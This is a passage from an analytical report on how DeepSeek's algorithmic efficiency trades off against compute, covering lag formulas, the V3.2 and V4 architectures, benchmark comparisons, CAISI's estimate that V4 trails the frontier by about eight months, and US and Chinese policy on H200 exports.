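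- Access effect: a given performance requires a smaller budget, so more developers can reach it.
- Performance effect: a given budget produces higher performance, so every developer can build a better model than before.

They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applies them to the amount of data a model needs. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware also became cheaper.

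Suppose one laboratory can spend 10²⁵ operations on a training run and another can spend 10²⁴, and someone publishes a method that halves the compute needed for any result. The smaller laboratory can now build what used to take 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the larger one what used to take 2 × 10²⁵, so the larger laboratory still has ten times as much effective compute. Allen suggests that DeepSeek's methods could benefit American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies can apply them to far more chips. This is true of the number of extra users they can serve, but the ratio of effective compute stays the same in this simple model.

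Amodei argues that companies put the savings from efficiency into smarter models, because a more capable system is so valuable. According to CSIS, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced after R1 that they would raise their spending on chips and data centers by nearly 50 percent in 2025, and the rent for H100s on Amazon's cloud service rose sharply. The companies may have made most of these plans before R1, so the increase doesn't prove that efficiency raises demand. It does contradict the prediction, made by people who looked only at the access effect, that demand for chips would fall after R1.

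Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions that change the result. For example, a leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, as with recognizing handwritten digits, where computers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that following the leader cheaply is very attractive for price-sensitive uses of AI, but that at the frontier, algorithmic efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes". They are substitutes in calculations of effective compute, where doubling efficiency makes up for halving the number of operations. But Rasser is right about competition, because a laboratory can't lead with good methods alone if its rivals have equally good methods and more chips.

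The leader's advantage grows if it increases its spending faster than others or keeps its methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. If a company releases a finished model, as DeepSeek did with V3, others can use it without needing any compute for training.

### How far behind a laboratory with fewer chips should be

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many months a smaller laboratory should trail a larger one. Let D be the larger laboratory's training compute divided by the smaller one's, and let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year at both. If their methods are equally good, the smaller laboratory catches up with the larger one's present level after t years, where:

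gᵗ = D, so t = ln D ÷ ln g

With a tenfold deficit, and effective compute growing 15-fold per year (5-fold from chips and 3-fold from methods):

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

If the smaller laboratory's methods are better by a factor m, and the larger one can't use them, the formula becomes:

t = ln(D ÷ m) ÷ ln g

| Assumption | Deficit (D) | Advantage in methods (m) | Yearly growth (g) | Lag in months |
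|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Smaller deficit | 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| Liang's estimate of a twentieth | 20 | 1 | 15 | 13 |
| Faster progress in methods (10× per year) | 10 | 1 | 50 | 7 |
| No further growth in chips | 10 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Smaller laboratory has better private methods | 10 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| Its methods make up for the whole deficit | 10 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Its methods are six months behind | 10 | 0.58 | 15 | 13 |

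A short lag is therefore not evidence that chips matter little. The smaller laboratory has a tenth of the compute in most of these cases, and its lag ranges from zero to two years. When the whole field moves quickly, even a large compute deficit leaves a laboratory only a few months behind.

The table also shows that a threefold private advantage in methods halves the lag, but if methods improve 3× per year, that advantage equals everything the field learns in a year. DeepSeek gave up any such advantage by publishing its methods. The leaders can have private methods too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up, assumes for simplicity that everyone benefits from new methods. If leaders keep their methods secret, followers could catch up much more slowly, though they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

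The lag grows if the smaller laboratory also adds chips more slowly. If its compute triples each year while the leader's grows fivefold, its effective compute grows 9-fold a year instead of 15-fold. The lag then lengthens by a little over two months each year, from 10 months to almost 15 after two years.

Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 allow a similar calculation for the United States and China. If the United States sells China access to computing power through American cloud companies, the American advantage falls to between 3-fold and 5-fold. With strict enforcement, it is between 5-fold and 17-fold, depending on how many chips China can make for itself. At 15-fold growth a year, a 3-fold deficit corresponds to a lag of 5 months and a 17-fold deficit to 13 months. If growth slows to 5-fold a year, the lags are 8 and 21 months. These figures are illustrative, because national totals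 are a poor guide to how much computing power a single laboratory can put into one run. The formula also leaves out distillation and released models, both of which shorten the lag.

People disagree about whether a difference of eight to thirteen months matters. Rhodium Group traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think AI systems may soon build their successors without human help, so a lead of several months could be decisive. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others who oppose strict controls see recursive self-improvement as a normal step in AI development. They argue that tighter rules would only make China self-sufficient sooner.

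### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

The lag formula treats the quality of a laboratory's methods as given, but researchers have to find those methods, and they need chips to test them. DeepSeek could make up for its shortage with talent only if good researchers can do with fewer experiments. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For research compute K and labor L, with r as the price of compute and w as the wage:

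σ = percentage change in K ÷ L, divided by percentage change in w ÷ r

If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and laboratories respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0 laboratories need them in fixed proportions. A standard formula for the research effort F that they produce together is:

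F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a laboratory with K = 1 and L = 1 produces F = 1, then loses 90% of its compute. If σ is 2, it can restore F to 1 with 2.8 times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5, F cannot exceed 0.2 however many researchers it adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, but the answer also bears on laboratories that are short of chips. They used two versions of the model:

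| Version | What counts as the input from chips | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Research compute, in operations | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Frontier experiments | Research compute divided by the compute for training current models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The baseline estimate implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The other estimate is negative, which the theory does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that experiments and researchers are almost perfect complements.

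The versions disagree because the price of an operation fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If an operation becomes half as expensive but the largest models need ten times as many operations, a laboratory pays five times as much to test an idea at full size. The four laboratories greatly increased their compute per employee over the period. In the baseline version, they appear to have switched to the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. In the other version, they spent a growing share of their money on experiments even though the price of experiments rose faster than wages, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

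Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The baseline uses better data, but accounting for the size of current models changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. The data for the other version are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the close fit. Their staff numbers include employees who do no research, and DeepSeek's data cover only 2023 and 2024.

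Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists compute for experiments as only a possible bottleneck, citing Whitfill and Wu.

DeepSeek could still do good research even if the pessimistic estimate is right. In the frontier version, research compute matters relative to the size of the models a laboratory trains. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute that also trains models a tenth as large can run just as many full-size experiments. It can find methods that suit its own models, but it can't check whether they work on models ten times as large.

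### Methods that pay off only at large scale

That limitation matters if some methods help large models more than small ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into two groups. Compute-independent ones save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, while compute-dependent ones bring little benefit, or even do harm, until the training run is large. They measure each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same result. They estimate from earlier papers that the gain is 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and they class both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range) and RoPE, each have a gain of about 1.7.

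They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each:

| Method | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

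Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their division, but the evidence is thin. The supposedly independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model only doubled in size, and neither dependent method did better than the standard design. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the standard design, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's own formula. The models were more than 300 times smaller than the active part of V3, and the experiments did not include mixture of experts.

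Gundlach and colleagues have stronger evidence from comparing how different model designs improve with more computing power. They estimate that progress in algorithms since 2012 has cut the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 20 for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, but by a factor of 3,360 for a run of about 10²². They conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small developers have. Limits on computing power could also slow the discovery of such algorithms, because one that would greatly improve a large model may look useless in a small test.

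An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), suggests otherwise. In a statistical model that let the benefit of new methods vary with scale, this variation accounted for almost none of the progress. The study relied on published results, in which better methods and larger budgets arrived together, so it could not separate their effects as cleanly as an experiment can. But Gundlach and colleagues' result relies on extrapolation and comes mostly from the transformer, which DeepSeek and its rivals all use.

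Mixture of experts matters most for DeepSeek because it is the largest source of V3's savings in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a twofold gain at any scale, while Sanderson and colleagues think its main benefits appear above 10²³ operations. Their upper estimate of an elevenfold gain is too high because it is the ratio of Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours to V3's, which also reflects every other difference between the two models.

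If the gain does grow with scale, publishing a method widens the leader's advantage. Suppose that a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and by a factor of 3 for the leader. The gap in effective compute then grows from 10-fold to 15-fold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the smaller laboratory's lag rises from 10 months to 12. This effect would not have kept DeepSeek from using mixture of experts, because V3's training compute was more than thirty times the level at which Sanderson and colleagues expect the design to become useful.

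## What DeepSeek's later models gained from efficiency and from more compute (V3.2 and V4)

DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, is essentially V3 with far more reinforcement learning and a form of attention that needs less compute. It is evidence of how far DeepSeek could get without a bigger pre-training run. V4, released as a preview in April 2026, is a new, larger network that took about three times as much training compute as V3, so it is evidence of what a bigger run added.

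### Sparse attention in V3.2

V3 compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work of attention over a whole text grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 avoids most of this work with a small extra component, the lightning indexer, which picks out the earlier tokens worth reading. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), Liu, Mei and colleagues at DeepSeek define the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as:

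score(t, s) = Σ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ), summed over the indexer's heads j

Here kₛ is a key for the earlier token, while the queries qⱼ and weights wⱼ come from the current token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The model then applies V3's attention (MLA) only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

At the end of a 128,000-token text, full attention now covers 62 times fewer tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less compute because the indexer has few heads and works in FP8. The KV cache doesn't shrink, because any earlier token might be needed later.

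DeepSeek added the indexer to V3.1, an update of V3, instead of training a new model. It first trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate the existing model's attention pattern. It then trained the whole network with sparse attention on 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the number used in V3's pre-training.

The change seems to have done little harm. An experimental version from September 2025 performed about as well as V3.1 in DeepSeek's tests and in users' votes on the comparison site ChatbotArena, and scored four points higher on an independent test with long texts. DeepSeek published the saving only as a chart of costs per token on H800s.

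### What V3.2 could not make up for

DeepSeek argued that developers of open models were spending too little compute on post-training. Its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10 percent of the cost of pre-training, up from around 1 percent two years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3.2 rivals GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro*. If DeepSeek meant V3's pre-training, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice what it reported for R1.

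In DeepSeek's tests, V3.2 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at reasoning. It solved 93.1 percent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 94.6 percent for GPT-5. A variant called Speciale, which DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer, reached a Codeforces rating of 2,701, against 2,708 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But Speciale wrote about 77,000 tokens per problem, while Gemini wrote only 22,000. DeepSeek made up for part of Gemini's advantage by using more computing power to answer each question, and every new question requires that extra computing again.

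Longer reasoning helped less with knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields, Speciale scored 30.6 percent and Gemini 37.7. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", and planned to use more compute for pre-training. It had no experiment to prove that less compute caused the gap, but V4 later provided a partial one.

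### How V4 handles a million tokens

DeepSeek describes two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Both accept texts of up to a million tokens, about eight times as many as V3.2.

V4 shortens the list of stored keys and values, using two methods that alternate from layer to layer. Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry, a weighted average that also includes the previous 4 tokens. The model computes the weights from the tokens. An indexer like V3.2's then selects the most relevant entries for each new token. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both kinds of layers also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

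For a text of a million tokens, the numbers per layer in V4-Pro are:

| Type of attention | Compressed or latent entries stored | Entries each new token reads |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2's sparse attention | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| Compressed sparse attention | 250,000 | 1,024, plus 128 recent tokens |
| Heavily compressed attention | about 7,800 | about 7,800, plus 128 recent tokens |

V4-Pro stores about 13 percent as many cache entries as V3.2, averaged over its two kinds of layer. DeepSeek says the whole cache is 10 percent the size of V3.2's. The rest of the saving probably comes from smaller entries and more compact number formats. The cache is about 2 percent of the size it would be under grouped-query attention with eight groups, or roughly 5 gigabytes instead of 250 for a network of V4-Pro's depth.

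At this length, V4-Pro also needs 27 percent as many operations per token as V3.2, and V4-Flash needs 10 percent. These figures apply to texts far longer than V3.2 was built for. DeepSeek also counts lower-precision operations as fractions of an FP8 operation. With short texts, attention accounts for little of the computation, and V4-Pro needs about a third more operations per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

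Compression reduces accuracy somewhat. When DeepSeek tested whether V4 could find particular passages in a long conversation, accuracy was steady up to 128,000 tokens and fell visibly after that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 percent, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3) but worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9).

Like MLA, the new attention mainly reduces the computation needed to generate answers. Pre-training began with passages of only 4,000 tokens, and at that length attention is a small part of the computation.

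### Constrained residual connections and Muon

Two other changes were meant to improve training. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole network, an arrangement called a residual connection. V4 carries four such vectors side by side:

X_next = B × X + C × F(A × X)

X holds the four vectors and F is the layer. A combines the vectors into a single input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes them with each other. This lets the network pass more information from layer to layer without giving each layer more work.

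Zhu and others had published this idea in 2025 under the name hyper-connections, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when the model had many layers. If B makes the signal 10 percent larger in each layer, the signal is more than 300 times as large after 61 layers. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires that B contain no negative numbers and that every row and every column add up to 1. Such a matrix can average the vectors but can't amplify them, even when many are applied in sequence. The extra connections make the pipeline stage in which they run take 6.7 percent longer.

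The other change was to train most of the parameters with Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and others introduced in 2024. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon works on the change to a whole matrix, which can be written as U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ lists the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces this with U × Vᵀ so that a few strong directions don't dominate the others.

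An exact calculation would be slow, so DeepSeek approximates the result with ten rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round turns a strength s into a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵. In the last two rounds a is 2, b is −1.5 and c is 0.5, so a strength of 0.8 becomes 0.996. Muon should reduce training compute because the model learns more from each step. DeepSeek reports faster learning and greater stability but gives no figure for either. The V4 report does not compare models with and without Muon or the new connections, so it is unknown how much they contributed to V4's results.

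V4's training was also less smooth than V3's, which never had to restart from an earlier copy of the model. V4's loss jumped repeatedly, even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier copy. DeepSeek found two remedies, capping extreme values inside the experts and choosing experts with a slightly older version of the model's parameters. The second slowed training by about 20 percent while it was switched on. DeepSeek writes that it doesn't fully understand why either works. Experience with a smaller model was not enough to predict these problems, which is one disadvantage for a laboratory with few large runs.

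Some of the work saved chip time, as in V3. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that chips can calculate for one group while the data for the next are being sent. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as without the overlap. DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit of four servers per token and stored the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. These take half as much memory as FP8 numbers, but current chips don't calculate any faster with them.

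### Three times V3's compute

V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. By the usual rule:

6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

V4-Pro used 2.9 times V3's training compute, 16 months later. At Epoch AI's growth factor of 4.6 per year for computing resources, a laboratory that kept pace with the field would have increased its compute almost eightfold in that time, so DeepSeek probably fell further behind in compute even as it scaled up. Grok 4, from xAI, has one of the largest published compute estimates for an American model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or some fifty times the figure for V4-Pro. That estimate comes from outside xAI, and Grok 4 is an extreme case, so the gap to other American models may be much smaller.

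DeepSeek's V4 report, unlike its V3 report, gives no GPU-hours or cost. At V3's cost per operation, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue estimates that if DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. His estimate uses the same rule of thumb and assumes 35 percent utilization, so it doesn't independently confirm the amount of compute.

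### Separating better methods from scale

V4-Flash and V4-Pro share nearly all their methods and differ mainly in size, and DeepSeek tested the base versions of both alongside V3.2's. The figure for V3.2's compute in the following table is V3's pre-training plus the sparse-attention stage:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | about 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
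| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual knowledge) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
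| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests with about 70 percent of the compute, though it did not improve on some others, including BigCodeBench and MATH. The gain came from better methods and data. It is not obviously faster than the trend, in which the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 per year. At that rate, matching a model from December 2024 should have taken less than a quarter of the compute by April 2026, so V4-Flash kept up with the trend only if its higher scores were worth roughly another factor of 3.

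V4-Pro took almost four times as much compute to train as V4-Flash and scored nearly twice as high on the two tests of factual knowledge. This supports DeepSeek's statement that the scale of V3.2's training limited its knowledge. But the extra compute may not be the only reason, because V4-Pro also has almost six times as many parameters in which to store facts, and DeepSeek attributes the higher scores to them.

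Scale mattered much less for reasoning. When DeepSeek let both finished models reason at their maximum length, V4-Flash scored 94.8 percent and V4-Pro 95.2 on the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics contest. The gap remained wide on SimpleQA Verified, where they scored 34.1 and 57.9, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, they scored 56.9 and 67.9. A laboratory short of training compute can thus come close to a larger model in contest mathematics by letting its own model write longer answers, but it has much more trouble catching up on knowledge and long practical tasks.

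### Prices and limited capacity

V4's prices roughly indicate how much its efficiency saves customers. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the cost of solving the same tasks with V4-Pro and with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4-Pro had a moderate advantage. It was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

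CAISI used the spring price of $3.48 per million output tokens. By August, DeepSeek was charging $0.87, about a quarter as much and 1.7 percent of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가*. Comparing DeepSeek with such an expensive model makes it look far more efficient than comparing it with a model of equal ability. Prices also include profit margins. DeepSeek had already announced a "relatively significant" price increase, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities*.

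Several details suggest DeepSeek was short of capacity. In September it launched V4.1-Flash, a successor to V4-Flash, at prices that double during peak hours (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). It had limited testers to 20 simultaneous requests per account (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek’s New Model Shows Significantly Improved Performance in Internal Beta Testing*, 2026). In early November its service failed twice within a week.

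Other companies had similar trouble, so none of this proves that a lack of chips was the cause. While testing V4, DeepSeek had to leave out some results for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their services were too busy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to answer many of DeepSeek's queries.

### How far V4 trailed the frontier

Estimates of how far V4 trailed the leading models range from two to eight months. DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months is based on reasoning tests, where V4-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-5.5 only hours before V4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek is back*, so DeepSeek could not include it in the comparison.

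CAISI arrived at about 8 months. Much as Ho and colleagues had done, it fitted an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks:

probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese models, and measured the lag as the time between the two lines. V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

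On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and V4-Pro has 800. The odds for GPT-5.5 are therefore higher than V4-Pro's by a factor of:

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

If V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

CAISI also calculated the lag using the scores in DeepSeek's report. Those scores would make V4-Pro about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek drew a more cautious conclusion than its benchmark table suggested.

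### Whether benchmarks understate the gap

The difference between two months and eight comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI's results for nine of them make this clear:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
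| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points on the first six tests and 35 points on the last three. The first six are well known, and the mathematics tests are too easy for current models to reveal much difference. The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are not public, so developers can't have trained on them, deliberately or by accident.

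DeepSeek's own data also support this. The company tested an earlier version of V3.2 and three American models on 50 artificial tasks it had created for training, such as planning a trip that meets many conditions. GPT-5 solved 62 percent on the first attempt and DeepSeek's model solved 12 percent, although the finished V3.2 soon matched GPT-5 on many published benchmarks. The V4-Pro preview solved 80.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's tests, almost the same as Opus 4.6, but only 12.8 percent of DeepSWE, another software engineering test, according to figures in OhmyNews.

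The 8-month figure is approximate. The three tests with wide gaps cover hacking, programming and abstract puzzles, and DeepSeek may have put less effort into some of these. V4-Pro solves 97 percent of contest mathematics problems but 32 percent of hacking challenges, so a single number describes its ability poorly, and its rank depends on how the evaluator weights the fields. The hacking test was the only cyber test of the nine, and CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score on it from a sample. CAISI's token limits may also have lowered the scores of V4-Pro, which needs long answers.

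CAISI isn't a neutral party either. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, the federal standards institute that houses it. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. Its estimate is better evidence than DeepSeek's because it doesn't depend on tests the developer chose.

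### V4-Pro's official version and V4.1

DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Pro with an official version, V4-Pro-0813, in August 2026. In DeepSeek's tests it came close to Claude Fable 5:

| Test | V4-Pro-0813 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| HLE | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| DeepSWE | 62.7 | 70.0 |

The score on DeepSWE had risen from 12.8 to 62.7 in less than four months. A model of the preview's size could evidently do much of what the preview could not. The jump could reflect a general improvement, or DeepSeek may have concentrated on this type of task after doing badly on it. Only tests that DeepSeek didn't know in advance can distinguish between these explanations.

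V4.1-Flash followed in September with 552 billion parameters. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis scored it 40 on its Intelligence Index, higher than V4-Pro-0813, at about a quarter of the cost per token. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) interpreted this as weakening the case for spending ever more on computing. But total size doesn't determine training compute, so a smaller model may have been trained with more compute than a larger one. Although DeepSeek's benchmarks put V4.1-Flash ahead of newer American models, Franzen found that early outside tests supported its value for money more than any clear lead in ability.

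V4.1-Pro was still in limited testing in November, according to 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026). In one developer's private test of 50 tasks, the model behind DeepSeek's service now reliably completed 32, compared with 24 for V4-Pro-0813. This was a single small test, and DeepSeek had not officially announced the version tested.

### Whether the lag has changed since R1

The available comparisons can be lined up by date:

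| DeepSeek model | Comparable American model | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek's tests | 6 |
| R1 (January 2025) | o1, counted from its first version | DeepSeek's tests | 4 |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5 | DeepSeek's tests | 4 |
| V4-Pro preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek's judgment of its reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| V4-Pro preview (April 2026) | GPT-5 | CAISI's tests | 8 |

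By DeepSeek's own measurements, the lag has hardly changed. The table's 4 months for R1 and CAISI's 8 months come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that the lag doubled. CAISI did not publish a comparable figure in months for R1, but it describes a lead of roughly 8 months as typical of the period it covers. The last two comparisons with GPT-5 also conflict, because if V3.2 had equaled GPT-5 in December, the much stronger V4-Pro should have been well ahead of it in April.

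DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening, because closed models were improving faster. The lag in time could still be constant, since 8 months of progress amounts to a larger difference in ability when the leaders speed up. Comparing release dates also understates the lag if the leading laboratories test their models for longer before releasing them.

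The lag also did not grow as much as the difference in compute would suggest. If effective compute grows 15-fold per year, a laboratory that trails by 8 months has about a sixth of the leader's effective compute. At that rate, a laboratory with equally good methods but a fiftieth of the compute, as in the comparison with Grok 4, would trail by 17 months. DeepSeek may have made up part of the difference with better methods, or with text from other companies' models. The leading American models may also have used much less compute than the estimate for Grok 4, but their developers have not published the figures needed to check this.

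## Which chips DeepSeek has used and can now get (2025 and 2026)

V4 was only months behind the best American models, and it probably took much less compute to train. If DeepSeek had advanced chips, V4 is not evidence that algorithms can replace them. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals in 2026, but it seems to have used some of Nvidia's best ones.

### Two chips that Washington allowed again

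In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, a slow chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a high of 95 percent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. In July the administration said it would approve H20 licenses, according to Mediafax's *Aflat în vizită la Beijing, șeful Nvidia laudă inteligența artificială chineză*.

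This time the Chinese government objected. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and the government barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The H20 is poorly suited to training, so a shortage would mainly have hurt DeepSeek's ability to serve users.

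In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200. The H200 is a Hopper-generation chip that has the same score under the export rules as the H100 and does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. The US Treasury takes 25 percent of every sale, and each chip must pass through the United States for inspection before it goes to China.

Very few H200s reached China at first. In late February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a House committee that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any sales. China had also limited purchases to "special circumstances". By mid-May the department had cleared about ten companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. On July 14 Kessler told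 Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Tom's Hardware reported in August that the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Each delivery equaled about half the computing power Liang had told investors DeepSeek had. American licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China, largely in Hong Kong. DeepSeek was not among the reported recipients.

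In November, Fernholz wrote in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that some 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. That number needs confirmation. According to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026), Kessler's testimony in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of these chips must have arrived in the four months after that testimony.

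Until 2025, American restrictions could explain why a Chinese laboratory lacked Nvidia chips. Since then, the Chinese government has also kept chips out, partly to create demand for Chinese ones, which makes the effect of the American restrictions harder to judge.

### Renting chips abroad

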